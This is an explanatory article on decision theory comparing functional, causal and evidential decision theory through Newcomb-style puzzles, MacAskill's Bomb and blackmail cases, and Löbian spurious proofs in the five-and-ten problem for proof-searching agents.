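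*Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supported Yudkowsky and Soares's research, includes a more conciliatory view of FDT. A correspondent suggests that people can't correctly formalise problems with very good predictors, but that their decision theories aren't wrong. On this view, FDT is a way to write such problems down so that the standard methods give the right answer. The disagreement is then about how to diagram the problem rather than which rule to use for choosing.

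### Two graphs for the same twins

MacDermott and colleagues draw that diagram with more detail. In a *mechanised causal graph*, every ordinary variable, such as an act or a prediction, has a second variable attached to it called its mechanism. The mechanism fixes how likely each value of the ordinary variable is, given its direct causes. The mechanism of an act is the agent's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's way of forecasting responds to that rule:

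prediction ← predictor's mechanism ← decision rule → act

For the twins, MacDermott and colleagues imagine that each agent can see that her opponent has the same source code. The code compiles into the same rule for both, but she can learn what that rule does only by deciding what to do. What would it mean to intervene on her rule?

It could mean changing what her own copy of the code turned into. Her sister's copy would be unaffected. The two rules match because they have a common cause:

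twin's act ← twin's rule ← shared code → own rule → own act

It could also mean changing how this code compiles wherever anyone compiles it. Then her sister's rule changes along with hers:

twin's act ← twin's rule ← own rule → own act

MacDermott and colleagues call these the physical and logical notions of causation. Both graphs describe the same machines, code and wiring, and differ only in what "changing the rule" means.

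| Theory | What it does to the graph | Newcomb's problem | Twins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EDT | Conditions on the act | One box | Cooperate |
| CDT | Intervenes on the act | Two boxes | Defect |
| CDT applied to rules | Intervenes on the rule, physical graph | One box | Defect |
| FDT | Intervenes on the rule, logical graph | One box | Cooperate |

EDT gives the same advice with either graph, because an agent who learns that she cooperates can infer her own rule, and from that her twin's. CDT cuts the arrow into her act, so her act is not evidence about her twin in either graph.

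In Newcomb's problem, an agent with an ordinary notion of causation can get the million by choosing a rule instead of an act. The third row shows that this approach isn't enough against a twin, because one copy's rule has no physical influence on the other's. FDT therefore evaluates rules and also supposes that a rule changes everywhere at once, two ideas that are easy to confuse.

The simpler route isn't always available in Newcomb's problem, either. The arrow from the agent's rule to the forecast is physically correct if the predictor examined the rule she ended up with. But if the predictor took the source code and compiled its own copy, the agent and that copy are related just as the twins are. On the physical graph, changing the agent's rule would then not change the forecast, and CDT applied to rules would take both boxes. The advice would therefore depend on how the predictor got its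 copy, which neither the agent nor the predictor might care about. FDT avoids this dependence, and that is one of the better reasons for wanting a logical graph.

The logical graph is hard to discover. If an experimenter assigned one twin a new rule at random, the other twin would carry on as before, so the experiment would reveal only the physical graph. MacDermott and colleagues know of no experiment that would reveal the logical graph, even in principle, and Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

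MacDermott and colleagues suggest *conditioning* on the rule instead. An agent can learn the probabilities she needs by observing others, and she cooperates with her twin because their rules are correlated whichever graph is right. They think this method differs from FDT only in problems that philosophers consider poorly defined, such as the smoking lesion. That exception may matter for Neal's two groups, where the question was whether to treat a correlation with a gene as a reason for choosing.

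### Supposing that a program did something else

A program's output on a given input is a matter of logic. If the twins' program outputs "defect", then it does so in every possible world, just as 678 × 987 is 669,186 in every possible world. FDT nevertheless requires an agent to consider what would happen if the program output "cooperate". Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" clause a *counterpossible*.

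Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, doubts that anyone knows how to reason with the counterpossibles that FDT needs. Mathematicians suppose impossible things, such as that there is a largest prime, but they do it to derive a contradiction. By that standard, everything follows from a false claim about what FDT outputs, so if FDT recommended two boxes, the opaque box would be both empty and full.

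An agent who supposes that her program outputs something other than its actual output may also have incoherent probabilities. She presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, which entails that the program doesn't produce the supposed output. She would then be certain of some premises while denying what follows from them, which the laws of probability forbid. This matters because *Functional Decision Theory* relies on a theorem by James Joyce, which derives the rule of maximising expected utility from simpler requirements on preference and belief. Schwarz points out that the theorem assumes coherent probabilities.

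It is also unclear what else the supposition would change. If FDT recommended defecting against a twin, its advice about countless other problems might stay the same, or some of it might change too. If some did, an agent might choose an act in this problem because of what a similar choice would achieve in another.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people reason about such things in practice. Mathematicians think sensibly about what would be the case if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is contradictory. An FDT agent has an easier task, since she only has to ask how the processes that compute her function would behave. The comparison helps while she is undecided, because she is uncertain about her output, just as the mathematician is uncertain about the conjecture. It helps less once she can foresee that FDT will tell her to cooperate. She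 must still work out what would have followed from defecting, whereas the mathematician has no use for a conjecture's negation once someone has proved the conjecture.

They also argue that CDT is no better off. If the world is deterministic, a causal theorist supposes that she does something she was never going to do. When she plays against a twin, she imagines two copies of one program giving different answers, which is like imagining that a working calculator adds 6,288 and 1,048 and gets 3,159. The parallel isn't exact. A calculator can break, and a stray particle or one of Lewis's small miracles could make one twin's machine depart from its program. Those events are possible, however unlikely, but no event would make the program itself output something different.

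Schwarz proposes that the agent instead suppose something possible, such as "I am the kind of agent who cooperates here", which is true of some agents and false of others. Yudkowsky and Soares had already rejected a similar proposal, that she suppose she uses a different decision function. They objected that the predictor modelled the function she actually uses, so to make the forecast change, she would still have to imagine everything that models that function behaving as if its output were different.

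That objection is right if the supposition changes only her. But somebody could have loaded a different program into both twins' machines. In the physical graph this is an intervention on the shared code, and it changes both twins together without breaking any law of logic. However, intervening on shared code can't explain why two calculators give the same answer if humans built one and aliens independently built the other. It can also bring in effects unrelated to the decision. If the shared code also set the twins' bank balances, the agent would treat a program's higher balance as a reason to do whatever that program does. Intervening on character traits had the same fault. FDT's impossible supposition is meant to change only the choice and its copies.

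Changing every copy's choice can also leave the agent worse off. Schwarz describes a man deciding whether to have children. He is sure that it would make him miserable, but he thinks his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, the son probably wouldn't exist, and he values existing even in misery. Under FDT, he should therefore have children. His father is in effect an earlier twin, but the son already exists, so he would be accepting a miserable life to secure something he can no longer lose.

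### What counts as the same program

The twins ran identical code, so they computed the same function. For most pairs of agents, it's far from obvious whether they do, and the philosopher William MacAskill objects that often no fact settles the matter. He imagines a foreign calculator just like ours, except that it prints a minus sign where ours prints none and omits it where ours prints one. If people there read the dash as marking a positive number, the two calculators do the same arithmetic. If they read it as we do, the foreign one gets nearly everything wrong, and nothing inside the machine determines which reading is correct.

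FDT needs an account of when two agents run the same function, because it lets another agent's act vary with the chooser's only if they do. It also needs an account of functions that are merely similar. Soares and Levinstein say that if a predictor runs a decent but imperfect approximation of an agent, its output should still vary with hers, but they leave the theory of similarity to future work. The exact inputs matter too. Yudkowsky distinguishes an algorithm, such as multiplication, from a computation, such as 678 × 987. Two people who follow the same algorithm but start with slightly different memories carry out different computations.

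One reply is to stop looking for a definition. A variant called *pragmatic FDT* has the agent decide in four steps:

1. Work out which act CDT recommends and what it is worth.
2. Look for correspondences that probably hold between her own decision process and other processes in the world.
3. For each one, find the choice that would be best if the other process followed suit, allowing for the chance that the correspondence isn't real and the other process ignores her.
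4. Make the best of these choices if it is worth more than the act from step 1. Otherwise do what CDT recommends.

A correspondence is a way of relabelling inputs and outputs. If f is the agent's function and g is the other one, the relabelling φ has to satisfy

g(φ(x)) = φ(f(x))

In words, relabelling an input and then applying g gives the same result as applying f and then relabelling the output. For MacAskill's calculators, φ leaves the buttons unchanged and reverses the sign on the display. Anyone who knows what our calculator will show can therefore work out what the foreign one will show, whether or not it "really" does the same arithmetic.

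To find correspondences, the agent can use any evidence an engineer would use. She can compare the code, run both processes on a wide range of inputs to see whether their outputs ever differ, or check a predictor's record with randomised trials. The match can be partial. Two negotiators might be alike only in how they respond to a low offer, and that might be all the agent needs to know.

For the twins, let q be the probability that the correspondence is real. Compared with defecting, cooperating gains

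q × $1,000,000 − $1,000

so pragmatic FDT recommends cooperating when q is more than 0.001. An agent facing a near-copy of herself will easily meet this condition.

This procedure is sensible and handles the foreign calculator, but it relies on informal judgement more than it seems to. When there is only one decision to match, it is very easy to get a match by relabelling. If the agent cooperates and a stranger defects, swapping the two labels makes their behaviour correspond perfectly. Testing on many inputs rules out most of these accidental matches, but someone must decide which inputs are relevant and how much agreement is enough.

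Those decisions matter because, with these payoffs, a 0.2% chance that a stranger's reasoning corresponds to hers is enough for the agent to cooperate with him. Under step 2, she considers only correspondences that are likely to be true, which would exclude the stranger, but the step includes no figure for "likely". Wherever she sets the cutoff, it will exclude some correspondences that would be worth acting on under step 3.

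The larger gap is in step 3, which assumes that if the agent's output were different, the other process's output would be different too. Tests can establish only that the two outputs match. Pragmatic FDT doesn't take a gene into account because nobody has seen a gene change with a decision. But nobody has seen a twin change with her sister's decision either. We see one output from each twin, and the outputs match. Someone who treats the twin differently from the gene has already decided to change the program everywhere at once. That decision may be right, but it can't be settled by testing whether two programs match.

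### Predictors that improve by degrees

MacAskill's other objection is that FDT makes the right choice depend on tiny improvements in the predictor, which he finds implausible. Suppose that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, and that a predictor looks only at nationality. FDT recommends taking both boxes, because the agent's choice can't affect her nationality. Now suppose the predictor gradually takes in more, such as her reading, her manner of arguing and eventually her train of thought, until it runs a full model of her. At some point it counts as computing her decision function, and FDT switches to recommending one box.

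A switch in the advice isn't strange in itself, since every theory that compares expected values has one. EDT switches from taking two boxes to taking one when the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%. At that point the two options are worth almost the same, so it hardly matters which the agent takes. MacAskill's case is different if computing the function is all or nothing, because the value of taking one box would then also jump after a tiny change in the predictor.

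Pragmatic FDT makes this gradual by using a probability. If the agent assigns probability q to the forecast following her reasoning, and otherwise treats the forecast as fixed, one-boxing again gains q × $1,000,000 − $1,000, which rises steadily with q. The usual verdicts for pragmatic FDT are two boxes against the nationality predictor, two in most cases against a shrewd person with good instincts, and one against a simulator. But the verdict about the shrewd person doesn't fit the formula. If there is even a 1% chance that his instincts follow the agent's reasoning closely enough to change with it, one-boxing gains $9,000. With the standard prizes, the formula switches from two boxes to one while the predictor is still very crude.

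The smooth formula also relies on an answer to the objection about identity. If no fact settles whether the shrewd person's hunch computes the agent's function, it is hard to say what the probability q measures. The agent could replace q with a degree of dependence, such as Sjölander's Δ, which measures how much the forecast changes when people follow a different decision theory. Δ varies smoothly, and using it doesn't require anyone to say when two algorithms are the same. But in the twins' case, Δ is zero if the experimenter changes one sister's theory and leaves the other's alone. To get any other figure, the experimenter would have to change both sisters' theories together, and CDT and FDT disagree about whether the agent may count such a change as her own.

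## Transparent boxes and the Bomb: predicting a choice that may never be faced

Neither twin could see the other's choice, and the opaque box in Newcomb's problem likewise hides the prediction. Gary Drescher's version makes both boxes transparent. The small box holds $1,000. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large box if and only if it expects the agent to take only that box *on seeing that it is full*. The question is whether an agent who sees the million should leave the $1,000 behind.

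Under CDT, she should take both boxes, as before, because her act has no effect on what is in them. Under EDT, she should now take both too. When the large box was opaque, taking it alone was evidence that it was full, but now she can see that it is full, so her choice gives her no further evidence. She gets $1,001,000 by taking both and $1,000,000 by taking only the large one. If she had found the large box empty, she should still have taken both under either theory.

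FDT tells her to take only the large box. MacDermott and colleagues attribute this to *updatelessness*, which means evaluating options without first updating one's beliefs on what one has observed. CDT maximises the expected value E[V | do(act = a), x], where x is what the agent has observed, and EDT conditions on x too. An updateless theory that intervenes chooses the decision rule r with the highest

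E[V | do(rule = r)]

which leaves x out. The predictor responds to the agent's rule, so the rule affects how likely she is to find the large box full. With a 99% accurate predictor, the four possible rules compare as follows:

| If the large box is full | If it is empty | Chance that it is full | Expected winnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take one | Take both | 0.99 | $990,010 |
| Take one | Take one | 0.99 | $990,000 |
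| Take both | Take both | 0.01 | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one | 0.01 | $10,010 |

To settle on taking one box, an agent has to compare rules without conditioning on what she sees. If she compares them while holding fixed that the box is full, she will prefer a rule that takes both. Taking one box here doesn't depend on the logical notion of causation that led FDT to recommend cooperating with a twin, because a version of CDT that chooses rules without updating also recommends one box, while a version of FDT that updates recommends both.

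### When updating changes the answer

MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) objects that it makes little sense to judge choices by beliefs one has since revised. Suppose you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but you have now tasted both and prefer hummus. By your earlier beliefs avocado is the better choice, yet you should obviously eat the hummus. Abram Demski, who defends updateless theories, answered in a comment that once we compare rules, the earlier beliefs favour "eat whichever I turn out to like" rather than avocado.

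Demski's answer is right, and a formula shows how far it extends. The expected value of a rule is

Σ P(o | rule) × (expected value of the outcome after o, under that rule)

where o runs over everything the agent might see. Suppose that the chance of each observation is the same under every rule, and that what the agent gets after an observation depends only on her response to that observation. The best rule then makes the best response to each observation separately, which is what an agent who updates would do anyway. This covers sandwiches and nearly all of ordinary life. The transparent boxes are different because the agent's response to a full box affects how likely she is to see one.

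Yudkowsky and Soares argue that agents who update here get results they regret. Before the predictor acts, a follower of CDT or EDT would pay up to $979,010 to bind herself to the best rule in the table. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if it is rational to commit to an act, it should be rational to act predictably as though one had. A difficulty specific to EDT is that its followers would pay to wear a blindfold, because they take one box when they can't see inside. This holds provided that the predictor knew about the blindfold and forecast what they would do while wearing it. So an evidentialist would pay to avoid free information, even though she knows she would want both boxes whatever she saw.

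### Forecasting a decision and forecasting a rule

The predictor in Drescher's problem forecasts how the agent would respond to a full box. In other versions it forecasts what she will actually do. The two kinds of forecast come apart when what she does depends on what she sees:

| The agent's rule | Correct forecast of her actual decision | Correct forecast of her response to a full box |
| --- | --- | --- |
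| Take one box whatever she sees | One box | One box |
| Take one if full, both if empty | Either forecast comes true | One box |
| Take both if full, one if empty | Neither forecast comes true | Both boxes |
| Take both whatever she sees | Both boxes | Both boxes |

An agent with the third rule can falsify any forecast of her actual decision. If the predictor expects one box and fills it, she takes both, and if it expects both and leaves the box empty, she takes one. No predictor can be accurate about her, so the description of the problem contradicts itself. A causal diagram shows the fault as a loop:

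decision → prediction → decision

The forecast has to follow her decision, but she sees the result of the forecast before she decides. Causal diagrams don't allow such loops. One could forbid agents from adopting the third rule, but MacDermott and colleagues prefer to let the forecast depend on the rule:

prediction ← decision rule → decision

prediction → decision

The lower arrow is there because she sees what the predictor did. This diagram has no loop, and it allows any degree of accuracy.

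The difference also affects what she should do with an empty box. Schwarz describes a demon that fills the box if it has predicted that the participant will one-box, without specifying whether the prediction is about her choice on seeing a full box or an empty one. An agent with the second rule might get a million or a thousand from this demon, since either forecast would come true. If she would take one box even when it is empty, only a one-boxing forecast can be correct, so Schwarz takes FDT to recommend leaving the $1,000 and going home with nothing if the box is empty. Drescher's predictor doesn't base its forecast on how she would respond to an empty box, so FDT lets her take the thousand.

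### Forecasting a response to something that cannot happen

Suppose Drescher's predictor never errs. If an agent would take both boxes on seeing a full box, the predictor leaves that box empty, so she never faces the choice it predicted. It is hard to say what this prediction is about. An infallible predictor could not have filled the box for such an agent, so supposing that it did is a contradiction, from which anything follows.

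The difficulty goes away if the forecast concerns the agent's response to an *input*. The predictor can run a simulation of her, show it a picture of a full box and record what it does. The simulation responds to the picture even though the picture is false. One can write this arrangement as a short computer program in which the agent takes both boxes whenever it receives the input "full", and the predictor tests this and then leaves the real box empty. Nothing impossible happens when the program runs, because the full box exists only in the test.

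On this reading, "you see a full box" could describe either the real agent or the simulated one. If it describes the real agent and the predictor is infallible, it is already certain that she will take one box. Some defenders of FDT conclude that anyone in this position should accept that she may be only the hypothetical version of herself. A reader put this to Schwarz, who replied that he is sure he is the real version. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), objects that the simulation may not be conscious and that a selfish simulation wouldn't care about the real person. Both objections were also raised against the simulation argument in the opaque-box case.

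Another of Schwarz's readers went further and argued that the cases in which FDT does worse than CDT are impossible, because an infallible predictor would never have put an FDT agent in them. Schwarz answered that his predictors are extremely reliable but not infallible, so an agent who would take both boxes can find a full box, though she rarely will. The objections below all concern predictors that occasionally fail, so the impossibility argument doesn't answer them.

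### The hitchhiker and the mugger

In Derek Parfit's thought experiment, a hitchhiker is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the promise but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Once she is safe, according to both CDT and EDT, she should keep the money. If she can foresee this, she can't honestly promise to pay, so the driver will probably leave her to die.

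In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, death costs her the equivalent of $1,000,000. Being rescued costs her $1,000 if she pays the driver and nothing if she doesn't. Adding $1,001,000 to each outcome gives $1,000, $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, the payoffs of the transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares ask why some philosophers would nevertheless pay the driver but take both boxes. They suspect the framing is responsible, since refusing to pay also betrays someone who has saved your life.

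In *counterfactual mugging*, a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $1,000. If it lands heads, the predictor gives her $1,000,000, but only if it forecasts that she would have paid after tails. The coin has landed tails. Judged before the toss, a rule of paying is worth

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

so an updateless agent pays. An agent who updates keeps her $1,000. No rule changes the chance of tails, but the agent's response to tails determines what she would receive after heads. Paying is harder to accept here than in the desert, because the hitchhiker who pays has already received her reward, whereas the mugger's victim knows that she will never get anything.

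The predictor could also use a digit of π, paying the agent if the digit is even and asking her for money if it is odd. If the digit is odd, it could never have been even. To justify paying, she has to judge rules as if she didn't yet know this fact of arithmetic, and it is unclear what else she should pretend not to know. She may never have been that ignorant, since she could have learned the digit years before she heard of the predictor. Demski suggests that every decision problem should come with a "construction", a definite process that puts agents into the situation, and that the agent should use the probabilities this process implies. This works for puzzles, because whoever writes one can specify the process, but it is less help to someone who doesn't know how she got into her situation.

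### Bomb

MacAskill devised a case in which following the best rule kills the agent. She must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. Left costs nothing but contains a live bomb, which will burn her slowly to death if she takes that box. A predictor, now long dead, simulated her to predict her choice. It put a bomb in Left if it predicted Right, and left the box empty if it predicted Left. It errs once in a trillion trillion times. It also left a note saying that it predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. She is the last person in the universe, has a happy life, and will never face another predictor.

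The description doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw. One commenter on MacAskill's post pointed out that if the simulation saw an empty Left box, it would have taken it, so a bomb in the real box means the predictor erred. In that case, the agent's response to a bomb played no part in the forecast, and an updateless agent takes Right like everyone else. The theories disagree only if the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing the bomb. The forum post *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* (2026) restates the case this way and replaces the $100, which is of little use to the last person alive, with several hours of cleaning up glitter.

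Keeping the $100, let D be the amount of money that would be as bad for her to lose as her life. Before the forecast, the two rules for responding to a bomb have these expected costs:

Take Right: almost exactly $100, since the predictor almost always foresees it

Take Left: D / 10²⁴, since she meets a bomb only if the predictor errs

Taking Left is the better rule unless D is more than $10²⁶, which is about a trillion times the yearly output of the world economy. If D is $10 million, the rule costs her far less than a trillionth of a cent on average. So under FDT she should take Left, even though she can see the bomb.

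The case for taking Left depends on the predictor's extraordinary accuracy. With a 99% accurate predictor and the same D, the rule of taking Left costs $100,000 on average and the rule of taking Right costs $99, so an updateless agent takes Right too. Left becomes the better rule only when the error rate is below about one in 100,000. Right is also the better rule if there is more than a one-in-100,000 chance that the predictor plants bombs whatever it forecasts. Nobody could plausibly be more confident than that about a dead stranger's methods, so under FDT a real person should hardly ever take the box with the bomb. But MacAskill stipulates the accuracy, and he objects to what FDT recommends when the agent is sure of it.

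### The objection and the defence

MacAskill proposes a principle he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*: an agent who is certain of the state of the world and of what each act would yield should choose the act that yields the most. She doesn't need expected utility theory for this, because there is no uncertainty to average over. FDT violates the principle in Bomb, and MacAskill considers its advice there worse than anything EDT or CDT recommends. FDT also violates it with the transparent boxes, though there the agent gives up only $1,000.

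Schwarz makes the same complaint about blackmail. Suppose you can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once, and you are certain that nothing like this will happen again. Under FDT, you should refuse if the blackmailer is good enough at picking people who pay, because people who would refuse are seldom threatened. Schwarz calls this insane, since you have already received the threat: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He also finds it odd that refusing gets its high value from cases in which no threat arrives, since nobody refuses anything in those cases.

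Bentham's Bulldog gives a version without a blackmailer. A predictor that is right 99.9% of the time puts everyone to sleep and wakes only those it expects to cut off one of their own legs thirty years later, for no benefit. Under FDT, someone who has been awake for thirty years should cut off a leg. Bentham's Bulldog grants that the disposition to do this is worth having but denies that it makes the act rational.

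Defenders reply that the critics look at only one branch of the problem. Demski takes the claim that updateless agents get the most utility to mean that their rules have the highest expected value under the probabilities that define the problem. In Bomb, the odds are a trillion trillion to one in favour of an empty box for anyone who would take Left. On this view, an agent who meets the bomb and concludes that her rule was foolish is like a gambler who loses a bet at excellent odds and concludes that it was a bad bet.

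The comparison leaves out what matters to the critics, which is that the agent in front of the bomb still has a choice. A gambler whose bet has lost usually has nothing left to decide. The agent is more like a gambler who has lost but could walk away without paying. Everyone agrees that the bet was good, and the dispute is about whether she should now accept the loss.

Counting winnings can't settle this either. As Schwarz says, if we compare agents in the same situation, CDT agents do better at the full box and under blackmail. They also do better when facing MacAskill's bomb. If we also count which situations the agents get into, FDT agents do better. Schwarz prefers to compare agents in the same situation, but admits that he can't prove this is the right test.

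The thought that she might be the simulation also doesn't help much, even if she cares about the real person. Suppose she expects every version of herself to take Right. She then has a substantial chance of being the real one, and under CDT she shouldn't risk her life to save somebody $100. Suppose instead that she is sure every version takes Left. The real person then almost never sees a bomb, so anyone who does see one is almost certainly the simulation. Taking Right would put a real bomb in a box the real person is going to take, so under CDT she should take Left. In both cases she should do what she already expected to do, so this reasoning can keep someone to the better rule, taking Left, but gives an agent who was going to take Right no reason to change.

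### The predictor as another player

A 2026 defence of FDT tries to explain why these verdicts look so strange by distinguishing two kinds of predictor. A *straight* predictor forecasts what will happen and doesn't visibly change the agent's situation in response. Nozick's predictor is straight, and the effect is much as if the agent chose first and the predictor then filled the box to match. A *counterfactual* predictor forecasts what the agent would do in a situation that may never arise. Drescher's predictor, Parfit's driver and the mugger all do this.

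Bomb needs a counterfactual predictor because of the note. A straight predictor would have to write the note before running the simulation, since the simulated agent must see what the real one sees. But the result of the simulation determines whether there is a bomb, so a note written beforehand can't carry information about it. For the note to be informative, the predictor must predict what the agent would do if she found this note and a bomb, and leave both only if she would choose Right.

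According to this defence, a counterfactual predictor is in effect another player in a game. In the ultimatum game, for example, one person proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the division. If the other rejects it, neither gets anything. The proposer makes a fair offer because she predicts that the other would reject a greedy one, though she never makes the greedy offer.

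Bomb corresponds to a game of ransomware. An extortionist can encrypt a company's data and demand $100. The company can pay, or refuse and suffer a large loss. Attacking a company that refuses costs the extortionist money, so it attacks only companies it expects to pay. A company that always refuses is almost never attacked. Once in a trillion trillion times the extortionist misjudges it, and the company loses its data. The policy is good despite this rare loss, but game theorists have long argued about whether one should keep a commitment after it has stopped being worthwhile. The critics and defenders disagree about whether to judge the choice made after an attack or the policy as a whole, and on this account the meaning of "rational" doesn't settle the disagreement.

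The comparison removes some of the strangeness, since few people would call a company insane for refusing to pay ransoms, even on the day it loses its data. The comparison also shows that the dispute about Bomb doesn't depend on FDT's impossible suppositions, because a version of CDT that chooses rules without updating would also take Left. Critics who object both to those suppositions and to taking Left are making two objections, and answering one would not answer the other.

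But it doesn't answer MacAskill. A real company that refuses to pay is usually thinking of the next extortionist, and MacAskill and Schwarz both rule out any next time. For a game played only once, a standard requirement in game theory is that each player's strategy be best from every point the game might reach, including points that the strategy itself makes unlikely. Paying meets this requirement and refusing doesn't, so the critics can draw on game theory at least as easily as the defenders can. The dead predictor also has nothing to gain or lose. We can invent preferences that would explain its behaviour, but they give the agent no new reason to act. To this extent, the argument only restates the disagreement in older terms.

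*reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* makes a stronger case, while conceding to the critics that taking Left may be irrational as a decision. Everyone agrees that one should commit in advance to refusing blackmail and paying the driver, if one can. So a sensible person should commit now, once and for all, to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to. If she later faces the bomb, she takes Left out of loyalty to her past self. This needs no unusual kind of causation, as long as she makes the commitment before the predictor examines her.

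A causal theorist can accept nearly all of this. MacAskill would apply CDT to dispositions as well as acts, as do the causal theorists who recommend cultivating a one-boxing disposition. The character in the post who takes Left does so because he could never live with having betrayed himself. Schwarz could describe him as a follower of CDT with unusual preferences, like the proud man in Schwarz's blackmail example who would rather be ruined than give in.

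That leaves the person who never made such a commitment and reads the note for the first time. She can resolve to be loyal to her policies from now on, but the predictor is dead, so her resolution can't affect what it did. FDT still tells her to take Left, because it would have been wise to commit to that. The appeal to loyalty gives her no reason to do it, since she has made no promise.

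## Programs that can deduce their own choice

When the boxes are transparent, an agent learns the prediction by looking. A program that has the predictor's code could calculate the prediction, and a program that has its own code could calculate what it is about to choose. If the program is deterministic, its code and inputs allow only one output. Every other option is logically impossible, yet the program has to work out what it would get by choosing one of them.

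*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) introduces the general problem with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He is outside the game, which is a function from button presses to pictures, so he can ask what each sequence of presses would produce. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change. Her action is also part of that world, so she has no function that takes her choice as an input. Under functional decision theory, she supposes that a fixed calculation gave a different result. This is a *logical counterfactual*, and the theory needs an account of what else would then be true.

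### What follows from an impossible choice

In formal logic, "if A, then B" rules out only one thing, that A is true and B is false. If A is false, the conditional is true whatever B is. Suppose a program has proved that it will take a $5 note, and now supposes that it takes a $10 note instead:

1. It takes the $5. So either it takes the $5 or it gets a billion dollars.
2. By supposition it takes the $10, so it doesn't take the $5.
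3. So it gets a billion dollars.

The same steps would prove that it gets nothing. Conditional probability doesn't help, because the program assigns probability zero to taking the $10, and conditioning on that would mean dividing zero by zero.

CDT can avoid this by cutting the act off from the program that produces it. That works well for choosing between two banknotes, but it also holds fixed what the program's copies do. Researchers who study proof-searching agents want the supposition of a different act to change what the copies do too. CDT also needs someone to specify which part of the world is the act. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, point out that an accurate description of a machine describes its transistors and has no single variable for its choice.

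### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take $5 or $10 and cares only about money. It has its own code and the code of the world, which simply pays out whichever amount the agent takes. In Demski and Garrabrant's version, the agent spends a long time looking for proofs of sentences of this form:

"If the agent takes the $5, it gets x, and if the agent takes the $10, it gets y."

The agent looks for a proof that if it takes the $5 it gets x dollars, and if it takes the $10 it gets y dollars, where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. If the agent searches for long enough, it always takes the $5, even though the $10 is worth more.

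The reason is Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955. It concerns formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Löb showed that such a system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" only for sentences S that it can already prove, even though we believe that its axioms prove only truths. So to prove S, it is enough to prove that if S has a proof, then S is true.

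This resembles a self-fulfilling rumour. A rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail, because people rush to withdraw their money, but somebody has to start the rumour. A self-fulfilling proof doesn't need anyone to start it. With □P for "P has a proof", the theorem is

□(□P → P) → □P

Now let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5, it gets 5, and if the agent takes the $10, it gets 0". The argument goes as follows:

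1. Suppose P has a proof.
2. The agent searches for long enough to find a proof in which x is greater than y, so it takes the $5.
3. The world pays $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent doesn't take the $10, so the second half of P is true as well, because its "if" clause is false.
5. So if P has a proof, P is true.
6. The formal system can carry out steps 1 to 5 itself, because it can describe both programs. It therefore proves □P → P.
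7. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof.
8. The agent finds it and takes the $5.

Everything the agent has proved is true. The conditional "if I take the $10, I get 0" holds because the agent never takes the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call this proof *spurious*, since the conditional's truth has nothing to do with what the agent would get by taking the $10. More thinking won't correct the mistake, because the agent's own behaviour keeps the conditional true.

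People can have equally strange beliefs about options they reject. Someone who knows she will take the $10 might say that she would have to be blind to take the $5. Her belief does no harm because the $5 is the worse option, but the agent's belief is about the better one.

The agent in this version takes the $10 by default and the $5 only if it finds a proof, but spurious proofs can also mislead an agent without that default. Suppose the agent instead looks for any proofs about what its actions lead to, shortest first. It would take the $10 here, because the honest proofs are very short. Vladimir Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* adds a long computation to the part of the world program that pays out the $10. The honest proof then has to cover that computation, so a spurious proof that skips it can be shorter.

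Slepnev also describes an agent that checks a proof from an outside adviser and follows it if it is a valid proof that some action is best. A malicious adviser can use Löb's theorem in the same way to find a valid proof that leads the agent to take the $5, so checking that every step is correct doesn't protect the agent.

An agent that is only 95% sure it faces this problem can still go wrong in the same way when it reasons about the case where it does. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* treats spurious proofs as one form of a problem that also affects agents that reason with probabilities.

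### Acting against a proof of one's own choice

Vladimir Nesov proposed a rule that stops the agent from proving what it won't do. Before comparing its options, the agent looks for a proof that it won't take some action, and if it finds one, it takes that action immediately. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) explains why this removes the spurious proofs. If the formal system proves only truths, the agent will never find such a proof, because it would respond by taking the action, which would make the proof's conclusion false. So the agent can't prove that it won't take the $10 and then derive anything at all from the supposition that it does.

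People call this rule "playing chicken with the universe". It solves the five-and-ten problem, but the agent deliberately undermines its own self-knowledge, and it might delete the rule if it could edit its code. Benson-Tilsen's agents also have an oracle that tells them whether any given sentence has a proof, which no real program could do in general. The rule is also hard to extend to probabilities, because making an agent take any action to which it assigns probability zero may only raise that probability to an infinitely small one.

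#### The order of the search

The order in which the agent searches for proofs can lead it to take the $5. Suppose that for the $10 it looks first for a proof that it would get 0, and for the $5 it looks first for a proof that it would get 5. It records the first result it proves for each and takes the action with the higher number. If there were a proof that it won't take the $10, there would also be a proof that it would get 0 if it took the $10. The agent would then record 0 for the $10 and 5 for the $5, and would take the $5. So if there is a proof that the agent won't take the $10, it won't take it, and by Löb's theorem there is such a proof.

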